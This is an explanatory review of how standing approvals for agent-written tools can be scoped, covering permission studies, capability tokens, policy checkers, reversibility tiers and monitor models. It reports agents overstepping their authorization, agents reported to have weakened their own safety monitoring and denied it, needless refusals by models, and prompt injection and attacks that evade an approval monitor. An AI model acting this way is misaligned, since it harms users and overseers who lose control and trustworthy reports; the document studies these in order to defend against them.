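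In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. About once a day, just after an app had used a sensitive permission, participants' phones asked whether they would have allowed it. Their answers had no effect on the app. In 60% of the 4,224 prompts, participants said they would have refused.

The researchers then simulated a phone that asks only the first time an app requests a permission. They counted how often each person's first answer about an app and a permission, such as a weather app and location, matched that person's later answers about the same pair. They also trained a statistical model to predict the answers from the circumstances of each request and the person's earlier answers.

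| How the phone decides | Matches, all participants | Matches, people who weighed context | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything after installation | 25.0% | 44.1% | 0 |
| Asks on first use | 84.6% | 64.5% | 12 |
| Asks on first use, separately for visible and unseen apps | 83.3% | 64.3% | 16 |
| Predicts from context and past answers | 92.2% | 75.5% | 24 |

The match rates are medians. Asking on first use looks fairly accurate overall, but it worked much better for some participants than for others. Just over half, whom the researchers call "Defaulters", allowed or refused nearly everything, so their first answer predicted the rest very well. The other 47% gave answers that varied with whether the app was visible, and for them the remembered answer was wrong more than a third of the time. Asking is most worthwhile for this second group, since the Defaulters could have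 set a single rule for everything.

Asking separately about visible and unseen apps didn't help, which suggests that visibility doesn't explain most of the variation. Predictions became much more accurate when the model also had the person's average refusal rate for similar requests, where similarity included which app was on the screen. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest that people become more cautious when a sensitive app, such as a banking app, is open, even if a different app is requesting the data. This is a guess, because the prompts on the phones didn't record people's reasons.

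Prediction cut the overall error rate from 15.4% to 7.8%, but with twice as many prompts. To choose prompts more carefully, the researchers then started with a model trained on other people's answers and asked the new user only about combinations that had not come up before. After 12 prompts, the median error was 3.2%. The error rate was higher among people who weighed context. For them, this method made 43% fewer errors than asking on first use, but still got about one decision in five wrong.

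The participants were judging past requests and knew that a refusal wouldn't break an app. They might have allowed more requests otherwise. But the simulation may overstate how well the real ask-on-first-use system works. Earlier work had found that 79% of first requests reveal no sensitive data. An app may first ask only whether the phone has a location service, and the user's yes then covers later requests that read the location. Similarly, Ana gave her approval when running the tool meant little more than four restarts.

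### From phones to agents

A phone permission gives an app access to one fixed kind of data. The location permission, for example, gives it only the phone's location. Approving an agent-written tool offers no such assurance, because the tool can do whatever its code and its account allow. If Ana's agent added a step that sends each pod's log to an outside service before deleting the pod, one approval would cover reading logs, sending data and deleting pods. Android would require separate permissions for comparable powers, such as reading messages and sending them. Michael and Roesner write that agents have "an arbitrary range of actions".

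An agent has so many possible actions that the same combination would rarely recur often enough for its software to learn from it. In the 2017 study, participants encountered about 12 combinations of app and permission in a month, and a few frequent combinations accounted for most requests. An agent, by contrast, can write a new tool every day and run it with inputs nobody has used before.

Users of AI agents also refuse far less often than the phone users did. Participants in the phone study rejected 60% of requests, which gave the model many refusals to learn from. Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten prompts, so a model that always predicted approval would match most of their answers but miss every refusal. Many of those approvals were also probably careless, and a model trained on them would learn to reproduce them.

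The finding that context matters is more likely to apply to agents than the error rates are. On phones, an app's visibility was a rough sign of whether people knew what it was doing. For an agent, the nearest equivalent may be whether Ana asked for the run or the agent started it overnight. It may also matter whether the run serves the task she set, just as phone users asked whether an app needed the data for its job. Nobody in these studies tested either factor with agents, and it is much harder for software to tell whether a run serves the task than whether an app is on the screen.

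In their phone study, Wijesekera and colleagues assumed that no app would try to exploit how the model makes decisions. An agent's software does face that threat, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make a harmful request look like one that Ana usually approves.

Agents also lag behind phones in letting users revoke a permission. Android users can revoke an app's access in the settings, and sudo users can cancel a remembered approval by typing `sudo -k`. Of the 21 proposed agent systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Two other systems turn a user's yes or no into a rule for later actions but give the user no way to undo it.

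Most of the five commercial agents they examined in May and June 2026 did better, but there were gaps. They found no way within the app to revoke a folder permission once a user had granted it to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. A new session started without the permission, but reopening an old session restored it. If Ana had granted access on Monday to finish one test and reopened that conversation a month later to check a detail, the agent would have access again.

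## How can a standing approval be given limits?

Most remembered permissions on phones and computers have only one or two limits, such as how long they last. That isn't enough for `clear_failed_pods`, because each of the four later uses differs from Monday's run in a different way. Ana's software could instead store her approval as a record with nine conditions. It would allow a run without a prompt if the run met all nine, and otherwise refuse it and ask a person.

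### The approval record

Ana's record might look like this:

| Condition | Ana's limit | How the software checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool digest | Monday's version | Computes the digest before each run |
| Callers | Ana's agent | Reads the caller's login |
| Place | The test cluster | Checks which cluster the tool will contact |
| Arguments | The selector is `tier=backend` | Compares the text |
| Largest effect | Ten pods per run | Lists the matching pods first |
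| Required state | Every pod is failing and has a controller | Looks up each pod |
| Purpose | To unblock a test | Confirms that a test run has stalled |
| Number of runs | Ten | Keeps a count |
| Expiry | Friday evening | Reads the clock |

Tuesday's run, with four new crashing pods that all have controllers, meets every condition. The four later uses don't:

| Later use | Conditions it fails |
|---|---|
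| The edited tool | Tool digest |
| The sixty pods | Largest effect, required state |
| Ben's run | Callers |
| The production run | Place, purpose |

The run on sixty pods fails two conditions, so the record would stop it even if Ana had forgotten to include one of them. This overlap helps because she can't predict on Monday what will go wrong. Ben's harmless run fails only one condition, so whoever manages the tool can let him use it by adding his name to the record.

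Purpose is the hardest condition to check. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), an agent must declare its intent before it gets a token for a tool call, and the software checks that the policy permits that intent. But an agent that has misunderstood its task, or that an attacker controls, can declare the wrong intent. Ana's record therefore relies on whether a test run has stalled, which the software can look up. This condition works much like "for pain" on an as-needed drug order. It would stop the colleague who clears crashed pods before a quality review, unless a test run had also stalled.

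Existing systems check parts of such a record. *ARBITER* (2026), a system for repairing Kubernetes applications, requires every proposed action to include its target, preconditions, expected effect, maximum size and a condition for reversing it. *TraceGrant* (2026) tracks an agent's remaining execution budget. *ToolFence* (2026) separates a tool's inputs into those with a fixed value, those that must come from a named earlier result, and those the agent may choose. For Ana's tool, the selector would be fixed and the pod names would have to come from the cluster's own list.

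Ordinary agent software usually sets fewer limits. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the inputs to each call by default.

### Tokens that can only get narrower

A record protects Ana only if an agent can't loosen its limits. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a web-service token whose holder can add conditions but can't remove any. The service grants a request only if every condition holds at that moment.

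The design uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose Ana's approval server has a secret key `K` and issues a token with two conditions:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  token number)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "cluster = test")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "pods ≤ 10")
```

The agent receives the token number, the two conditions and `s2`, but not `K`, `s0` or `s1`. To add the condition "Tuesday only", it uses `s2` as the key for the next step and passes on the result. To remove "pods ≤ 10", it would need `s1`, which it can't work out from `s2`. Adding "pods ≤ 100" wouldn't help, because the limit of ten would still apply. The server knows `K`, so it can recompute the chain and detect any tampering.

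Macaroons would help when Ben's agent tells a subagent that "the tool is approved". The agent would have to give the subagent a token, and could add further conditions to it first. The subagent could then do only what the token allowed, regardless of its instructions.

A condition can also require proof from another service. In one of Birgisson and colleagues' examples, the owner of a private image shares a link that works only for people whom a separate service confirms as members of a group. Ana's token could require the `data` team's agreement before the tool touched that team's pods. It could also require confirmation at every run that Ana had not withdrawn her approval.

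Anyone who obtains a macaroon can use it, so Ana's token would need a condition naming the caller. Only the service that issued the token can verify it, because that takes the secret key. The token doesn't change with use, so the server would have to count the runs.

*AIP* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers have proposed macaroon-based tokens for AI agents. It argues that macaroon conditions are too simple for time limits, budgets or limits on a tool's inputs. The objection is convincing for budgets, which need a count. But the examples in the 2014 macaroons paper already include an expiry time and a permitted range of inputs.

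### Rules for an agent's tools

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar principle to tool calls. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its inputs. Software compares each call with the rules, without consulting a language model, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If `A(P)` is the set of calls that the current policy allows and `A(P′)` is the set that the proposed one allows, the software tests whether

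```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

The system checks whether a new policy would allow any call that the current one blocks. It uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to look for such a call. If there is none, the change only narrows the policy and takes effect at once. Otherwise, the change needs approval. Lowering Ana's limit from ten pods to five would only narrow the policy. Lowering it to five while adding the production cluster would need approval, because the new policy would allow some calls that the old one blocked.

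Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of tasks that include prompt injections. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on one set and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the other. The agents completed about as many of their proper tasks as before. In these tests, the software approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the improvement didn't depend on human judgement.

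On the first set of tasks, the initial policy alone cut successful attacks to 2.5%. Only 6% of the later changes were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. Both figures come from agents running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer models resisted more of the attacks without Progent, but it improved their results too.

Progent's rules depend on a tool's inputs, not on what those inputs match in the outside world. The sixty-pod run uses the approved tool with the approved selector, so Progent would allow it. Ana could add a second input, `max_pods`, and have the code stop if the selector matches more pods than that. A rule that allows only values up to ten would then limit each run to ten pods, as long as nobody changes the code.

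Shi and colleagues have revised Progent since 2025. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that the third version added the solver's test for expansions, and criticises Progent for not checking whether a rule is workable. NOMOS turns an organisation's written policies into checks on tool calls.

An agent that writes its own tools might also give itself new powers. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon designed to prevent this. When an agent starts, the software gives it a token for each power it has been granted, such as access to one folder. Any program the agent writes must list the tokens it needs, and it can't run with a token the agent lacks.

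If a similar system gave Ana's agent a token that could delete pods only in her team's namespace, no tool the agent wrote could delete pods elsewhere. This limit would also stop the chain of `label_pods` and `clear_failed_pods`, but it wouldn't prevent a harmful deletion inside that namespace.

### Tiers by reversibility

Limits matter less when somebody can undo a mistake. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) describes Emily, an agent that had managed a production cluster for six months. Emily's actions fall into three tiers: reading, changes it can make alone within limits, and changes that a person must approve. An action's tier depends partly on how easily the action can be reversed.

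Before Emily makes a change in the middle tier, the software saves the current state. It then watches the service and restores the saved state if performance gets worse. If it has already reversed two changes during the same incident, a third attempt waits for a person. Odmark and colleagues don't compare Emily with and without these tiers, so their results can't show how much harm the tiers prevent.

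The method works for stored settings, which the software can write back, but not for deleted pods. Ana's tool could copy each log before deleting the pod, which would greatly reduce the harm in the production run. But copying the log wouldn't complete a database conversion that had stopped halfway.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action, from R0 to R4. R0 actions change nothing. R1 actions must be exactly reversible, while R2 actions may leave a small lasting difference that the user accepts. R4 includes sending information to outsiders and any call the software doesn't recognise. By default, the software asks a person about everything from R2 upwards.

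The same tool can belong to different classes depending on its inputs and on whether somebody saved the earlier state. Restoring that state can also erase edits that somebody else has made since, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests.

Sorting actions this way didn't reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs of other researchers' agents. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule of asking before every change. It asked about the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, while the simple rule did so in 18. All 11 extra cases depended on treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data.

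People may also disagree about the classes. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed, only 75 ratings matched the project's own draft list.

Podala Narasimha bases the limits on both the kind of action and where it runs. In his design, which he has not tested, a tool that deletes things needs approval on development clusters and can't run in production at all. Ana would therefore have to approve her tool every morning, which is too strict for restarting four test pods.

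### Standard changes

IT departments already pre-approve routine work. In ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, a "standard change" is a low-risk, well-understood change that the organisation has authorised in advance. Staff follow a written procedure and log each use, but don't need new approval. The organisation assesses other changes individually, with a faster process for emergencies.

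In a standard change, the organisation authorises a procedure for a particular situation, which is closer to scoped approval than to approving a tool once. "Restart crashed pods that have a controller, on the test cluster" could qualify, but "Delete every failing pod with this label" should not, because its risk depends on which pods have the label when it runs.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents. In the arrangement it describes, service restarts are approved in advance, but destructive operations, such as deleting a folder and its contents, need confirmation every time.

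It also warns against extending an agent's authority just because people usually approve its proposals. If reviewers correct the same error in every proposal before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, but the agent would repeat the error if it worked alone. So Ana's company should also record what reviewers changed before approving each proposal.

### What current products offer

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during the work, and 14 accepted written rules. None offered a principled way to both widen and narrow an agent's boundaries as its work changed.

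Claude Code is an example of how the usual options work. Suppose Ana's agent runs her tool as a shell command that names the script and the selector.

| Option | How Claude Code uses it | What it would cover for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Available for any action it asks about | One run |
| Session | Edits to files | Nothing, because the tool runs as a command |
| Project | Shell commands | The same command in every later session in that code repository |
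| Always | A broad rule, or a mode that skips prompts | Nearly anything her agent does |

The project option is the closest to a scoped approval, but it limits only where the agent works and the text of the command. It would allow the edited tool and the sixty pods, because the command text is the same in both cases. It could also allow the production run, since Kubernetes' command-line program usually reads which cluster to use from a separate settings file. Ben's run would still need approval unless the team put the rule in its shared settings.

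Anthropic calls rules meant to limit a command's inputs "fragile". For example, a rule written to cover web requests to GitHub misses a request if the agent puts an option before the address. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that the choice would allow. This is a sensible safeguard, but the prompt shows which commands the rule would allow, not their effects on a cluster.

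Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes two other features that would suit a tool like Ana's. In one mode, Claude Code runs tools approved in advance and refuses anything that would need a prompt, so an overnight run can't stall waiting for an answer or exceed its permissions. The developer of an MCP tool can also mark it as requiring a person, and no mode overrides this.

Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute for testing AI models, has more precise rules. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, a rule can depend on the values of a tool's inputs, and it applies only if every input it mentions is present. If Ana's tool had no default limit, a call that omitted `max_pods` would be unlimited, and a rule forbidding large values wouldn't catch it. Her rule should instead allow only calls that set `max_pods` to ten or less.

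### An illustration of the costs

Limits take time to write and will block some harmless runs. The following example uses invented figures to compare these drawbacks with those of asking for approval every time or never asking.

Suppose an agent runs a tool 200 times, 1% of the runs are harmful, and each harmful run is 1,000 times as bad as having to answer a prompt. If answering takes 16 seconds, the median for a conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, a harmful run is as bad as losing about four and a half hours of work.

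- **Unlimited reuse.** The two harmful runs cost 2,000.
- **Asking every time.** The prompts cost 200. If reviewers catch 17% of harmful runs, the rest cost 1,660 on average, for a total of 1,860. If they catch 5%, the total is 2,100, which is worse than never asking.
- **Limits.** The software refuses 10% of the runs, and each of the 20 refusals costs 5 to deal with. The limits stop 80% of the harmful runs, so the rest cost 400 on average, for a total of 500.

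The 17% and 5% are the shares of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped early and late in their sessions. In general, the average cost per run is:

```
unlimited reuse:    p × H
asking every time:  q + p × (1 − c) × H
limits:             r × k + p × (1 − s) × H
```

`p` is the share of runs that are harmful, `H` is the cost of a harmful run, `q` is the cost of a prompt, and `c` is the share of harmful runs that reviewers catch. Limits block a share `r` of all runs, at a cost of `k` per blocked run, and stop a share `s` of harmful runs. Asking before each run costs less than unlimited reuse only if `c` is greater than `q / (p × H)`, which equals 10% in this example.

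The ranking depends on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them, with reviewers catching 17% unless the row gives another figure.

| Assumption changed | Unlimited reuse | Asking every time | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1,860 | 500 |
| A harmful run costs only 50 | 100 | 283 | 120 |
| Reviewers catch 90% of harmful runs | 2,000 | 400 | 500 |
| Limits stop only 10% of harmful runs | 2,000 | 1,860 | 1,900 |
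| Limits refuse half of all runs | 2,000 | 1,860 | 900 |
| A person reviews each refused run and catches 17% of the harmful ones | 2,000 | 1,860 | 1,828 |

Unlimited reuse works best when mistakes do little harm. Asking for approval every time works better than these limits only if reviewers catch more than 85% of the harmful runs, or if the limits are so badly chosen that they stop hardly any. Refusing too many harmless runs matters less, because a refusal does much less damage than a harmful run.

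The last row is the most worrying. The total of 500 assumes that a harmful run refused by the limits stays blocked. If the software turns each refusal into an ordinary prompt and Ana approves it without much thought, limits prevent almost no more harm than asking every time. She might do better than 17%, because about 8% of the refused runs would be harmful, compared with 1% of all runs, and because she would see far fewer prompts. The software should still show her what the run would delete and which limit it exceeded.

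The example leaves out the time it takes to write the limits. Compared with asking every time, the limits save 1,360 units, or about six hours, over 200 runs. For a tool that runs only five times, they save about nine minutes, so a detailed record may not be worth writing.

Tools that could do severe harm may need both limits and prompts. With limits in place, asking about the remaining 180 runs would impose a burden of 180 units and prevent only 68 units of harm on average. If a harmful run did 100,000 units of harm, the same prompts would prevent 6,800 units on average.

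The studies described here don't measure how many harmful runs such limits would stop, or how many harmless ones they would block, when agents reuse tools they have written. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends counting wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents.

A company could estimate the share of harmful runs from its own logs. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test for agents that maintain Kubernetes applications, includes a measure that would help. The measure is the share of an agent's interventions that reach beyond the services affected by a fault or break a safety rule.

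### Limits are hard to write

People make mistakes when they write rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. Language models make mistakes too. The survey of 21 products cites a system in which a model wrote the safety rules and missed nearly 30% of the necessary ones.

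But Ana doesn't need to foresee every danger. A limit of ten pods stops the run on sixty, whatever the reason for the increase. Her company could also supply standard limits for common kinds of tool, so she would only have to fill in the cluster and the number of pods. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) predicts that agents will gain authority in a similar way, through many narrow permissions for reversible actions.

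### Users widen them

A limit that blocks harmless runs annoys people, and many users of coding agents have written rules broad enough to allow almost any command. Ana might raise the limit from ten pods to a hundred on a busy morning and never lower it.

The software could treat any increase as temporary, so the limit would return to ten the next day. It could also use a test like Progent's to show her what the change would newly allow, such as "runs that delete 11 to 100 pods". This wouldn't stop someone determined to remove the limits, but it would prevent a single click from changing them permanently.

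### Agents may draft their own limits

Ana's agent wrote the tool, so it will probably also propose the limits. If it suggests a hundred pods, she may accept the number without thinking, even though she would have chosen ten herself. Even an agent that isn't malicious may propose loose limits, because they make its tasks easier to finish.

The software could instead draft the record from Monday's run. The draft would allow the tool to delete four pods with controllers on the test cluster, and Ana would have to add anything broader herself. The software could also get some of the facts from the tool's code. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that scans the code an agent has just written for calls to sensitive tools and, if it finds one, pauses for approval before the code runs. A similar scan would show Ana that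 the tool deletes pods, however the agent described it.

The agent must also be unable to edit the record after she approves it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific work, lets agents edit files in a user's project folders but requires the user's approval before they write elsewhere in the home folder, partly because the agent's own permission settings are stored there. For the riskiest actions, *Context Kubernetes* (2026) requires the person to log in again and approve through a separate channel that the agent can neither read nor write. None of the four agent platforms it examined worked this way.

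### When to ask again

Any run that fails a condition should go back to a person, but not every failure should end the whole approval. If Ben tries to use the tool on Wednesday, Ana's own run on Thursday can still go ahead. The re-approval triggers for her tool could work like this:

| Trigger | What it ends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The code or one of its libraries changes | The whole approval | Someone who can read the code |
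| The tool's account gains new permissions | The whole approval | The cluster's administrator |
| The number of runs or the time runs out | The whole approval | Ana |
| A run causes harm, or somebody reports a bug | The whole approval | Ana and the people affected |
| Ana withdraws her approval or leaves her job | The whole approval | Whoever looks after the cluster |
| Someone new wants to use the tool | Permission for that run | Whoever manages the tool |
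| The tool would act in a new place | Permission for that run | The people responsible for that place |
| Too many pods match, or one has no controller | Permission for that run | The owners of the pods |
| No stalled test explains the run | Permission for that run | Ana |

The last column matters because Ana is often the wrong person to ask. If the tool is about to delete another project's one-off jobs, she may not know what those jobs were doing, but their owners probably do.

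Repeated refusals should also be a trigger. Emily's rule of waiting for a person after two reversals could be adapted to suspend the whole approval after two refused runs in a week. By then, the cluster may have changed too much for Ana's limits to suit it.

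## Can the agent judge whether an old approval still applies?

Ana's record stops a run on eleven pods and allows a run on ten, even if the eleven are harmless to delete and one of the ten holds a log that a colleague needs. Her company could instead leave the decision to a language model. The agent, or a second model that checks its actions, would estimate from Ana's past approvals how likely she is to approve the new run. If the likelihood was high enough, the tool would run. Otherwise, the software would ask her.

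Agency law similarly requires human agents to interpret an instruction in light of what they know when they act. If this approach worked for AI agents, Ana would get no prompt on Tuesday and a useful question on Thursday, and she wouldn't have to write any limits. The approach requires a sound way of reasoning from an approved case to a new one, and models that can do it reliably.

### An instruction as evidence

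*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose instructions leave something out. Alice, an engineer, wants it to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function, a formula that scores each route, and the robot takes the route with the highest score. Alice expects only dirt and grass, so she never thinks about lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight through it.

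Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's formula as evidence of what she wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that she is more likely to write a formula if it produces good results, by her own standards, in the places she has in mind:

```
P(formula | true wishes)  ∝  exp(β × V)
```

`V` measures how well the formula serves her true wishes in those places, and `β` measures how reliably she picks good formulas. The robot infers from the formula which wishes could have led her to write it.

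The places Alice had in mind had no lava, so she could have written the same formula whether she hated lava or didn't mind it. The robot considers both possibilities and takes the route that does best in the worst case, which goes around the lava. In simulated maps, robots that reasoned this way avoided lava much better than robots that took the formula literally, but they did less well when a program had first sorted the terrain into familiar types, which made it harder to infer what Alice might have wanted.

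Several different wishes could also have led to Ana's approval:

| What Ana might have wanted | Pods deleted on Monday | Pods deleted on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every failing pod with the label | 4 | 60 |
| Delete only those with a controller | 4 | 45 |
| Restart a handful, and stop if there are more | 4 | 0 |

All three lead to the same result on Monday, so we can't tell from her approval that day which one she had in mind. They also lead to the same result on Tuesday, when four new pods are failing and all have controllers, so the agent can go ahead. On Thursday they lead to different results, so the agent should ask.

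This works only if the agent considers the right possibilities. None of the three wishes in the table mentions logs, so all three would also allow a production run on four pods with controllers, and the agent would delete the evidence without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work well unless the possibilities include something close to what the person really wants.

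Their robot avoids anything unfamiliar, so it also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. They suggest that it could ask its designer follow-up questions instead. But how useful the answers are depends on `β`. If Ana often clicks yes without reading, her approvals are weak evidence even about the runs she saw. A careful agent would then have to ask her more often, and more prompts could make her more careless.

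### How far does one approved case reach?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of situations in which some mistakes are irreparable. In each one, it either acts on its own or asks a human mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent never finds out how risky its own choices were, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

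Their main assumption is that an answer for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Let `m(x)` be what the mentor would do in situation `x`, `safe(x, a)` the chance that action `a` avoids a catastrophe there, and `d(x, x′)` the distance between two situations, which measures how different they are. Then:

```
| safe(x, m(x)) − safe(x, m(x′)) |  ≤  L × d(x, x′)
```

The left side is the difference in safety between taking the right action for `x` and reusing the mentor's action from `x′`. The number `L` sets how quickly reusing that action can become unsafe as the situations diverge.

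The agent first chooses an action with an ordinary learning method. It then finds the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If the distance is greater than a threshold `ε`, it asks for help. Otherwise it acts, and a wrong choice adds at most `L × ε` to the risk. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a bound on the total:

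```
total extra risk  ≤  L × ε × R
```

The extra risk is the risk beyond what the mentor would have incurred, and `R` is a limit on how many wrong choices the learning method is expected to make.

As an invented example, suppose the distance between two runs is the difference in the number of pods divided by 100, plus the difference in the share of pods without a controller. Let `L` be 0.5 and `ε` be 0.05. The only approved case is Monday's run on four pods, all with controllers.

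| Run | Pods | Share without a controller | Distance from Monday | Most that the risk could rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 5 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.5 percentage points | Runs |
| Thursday | 60 | 25% | 0.81 | 40.5 percentage points | Asks |

Because the measure of distance leaves out the cluster and the logs, a production run on four pods with controllers would have a distance of zero, and the agent would go ahead without asking. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm and the other 3.1 mm, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped above 3 mm, comparing sizes would be misleading, and a good measure would have to treat the two spots as very different.

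Somebody could add a term for production clusters, but they would have to think of it beforehand, just as with written limits. A language model might do better, which is the best argument for letting one judge similarity. It was trained on many accounts of engineers investigating faults, so it could recognise that logs matter in production even if nobody has listed them.

As the number of runs grows, the bounds on total extra risk and on the share of runs in which the agent must ask its mentor both approach zero, but only if the mentor's choices follow a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that without this condition, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would.

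The improvement is also slow when many facts matter. Ignoring constants, the 2025 bound on the number of questions grows as `T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))` for `T` runs and `n` facts. Over 1,000 runs, that allows about 180 questions if one fact matters and about 730 if ten do (Ana's record has nine conditions).

The agent is guaranteed only to be nearly as safe as its mentor. If the mentor approved dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's 1,053 testers did, the agent would learn to allow them.

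The agent in these papers counts only the mentor's own answers as known cases. This restriction is important for a stored tool. If Ana's agent also counted every earlier run that nobody had complained about, the threshold in the example would let it go from 4 pods to 9, then to 14, and reach 60 in twelve steps without asking her. If it compared every run with Monday's approval, it would have to ask as soon as a run reached 10 pods.

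### A second model as the judge

Claude Code's auto mode already uses a second model to decide whether the user has authorised an action. The model's instructions are to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, it should treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to make changes.

Anthropic tested this in March 2026. The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

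These figures reflect a compromise between missing overreach and blocking ordinary actions. A quick first check missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. A slower second check reviews whatever the first one flags, which removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets more overreach through. Out of 200 ordinary actions, the first check alone would wrongly block about 17, and the two together about one.

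In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change. That request didn't clearly cover overwriting the code's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the model treated that approval as covering more than it did. Anthropic calls evidence like this "approval-shaped evidence". It tried rewording the model's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm. Ana's Monday approval could mislead the model in the same way.

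Anthropic also varied the model's input. Adding the agent's own messages and the results of tool calls made the model worse at catching the overreaching actions. When the input contained only the tool calls, without the user's messages, the model missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The version in use gets no tool results, so on Thursday it would receive the same request and command as on Monday, but not the list of sixty pods.

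By August 2026, Anthropic had begun to give the model more facts about the systems an action would affect. For instance, it now shows the model any unsaved code changes before a command that could discard them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by adding this kind of context. The share of attacks the model missed fell from 12% to 7%. For Ana's tool, the equivalent would be to show the model which pods the selector matches.

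The tester experiment from August is less relevant to old approvals, because its commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user had approved. Neither set of tests specifically covers a stored tool that somebody approved weeks earlier.

### Agents that judge for themselves

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within their instructions when no software stops them. They collected 44 real cases in which agents had gone beyond their instructions and built 286 tasks from them. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. In one run of this task, the agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

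The researchers tested 24 configurations, combining four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent frameworks, over 6,864 runs. The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% for the best configuration to 26.6% for the worst. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Agents were also not reliably more careful when the unauthorised action would cause direct harm.

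All the tasks are based on situations where agents had already overreached, so the rate in everyday work may be much lower. But the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had specified for each task, so they would have missed any others.

The study also compared 87 pairs of tasks in which one version pushed the agent to overreach with a malicious instruction and the other with an ordinary pressure from normal work. The agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious instructions. This may be because developers train models to distrust planted commands, whereas an ordinary pressure looks like part of the job, but the study didn't test this explanation. The alert in the production run is an ordinary pressure, since nobody is attacking the agent and clearing the pods looks like a helpful way to stop the alert.

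According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring during tasks, and that one later denied it.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, effort level and field of work. Agents may be more likely to ask in tasks where the boundary is easier to see, however, so the result doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach. The user was also simulated, refused every unauthorised proposal and never tired of questions. Real users approve most prompts, so asking them would probably help less.

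### Too many questions and too few

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measures both how often agents overreach and how often they ask unnecessarily. It uses 156 short scenarios, each of which proposes an action. Ten models chose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse, and Pochampally compared their choices with the majority view of three computer science students. The table shows results for four of the ten models.

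| Model | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

All ten models held back needlessly in roughly 20% to 30% of cases, but their rates of overreach varied far more. Some of these errors are matters of opinion, because the students were unanimous about only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

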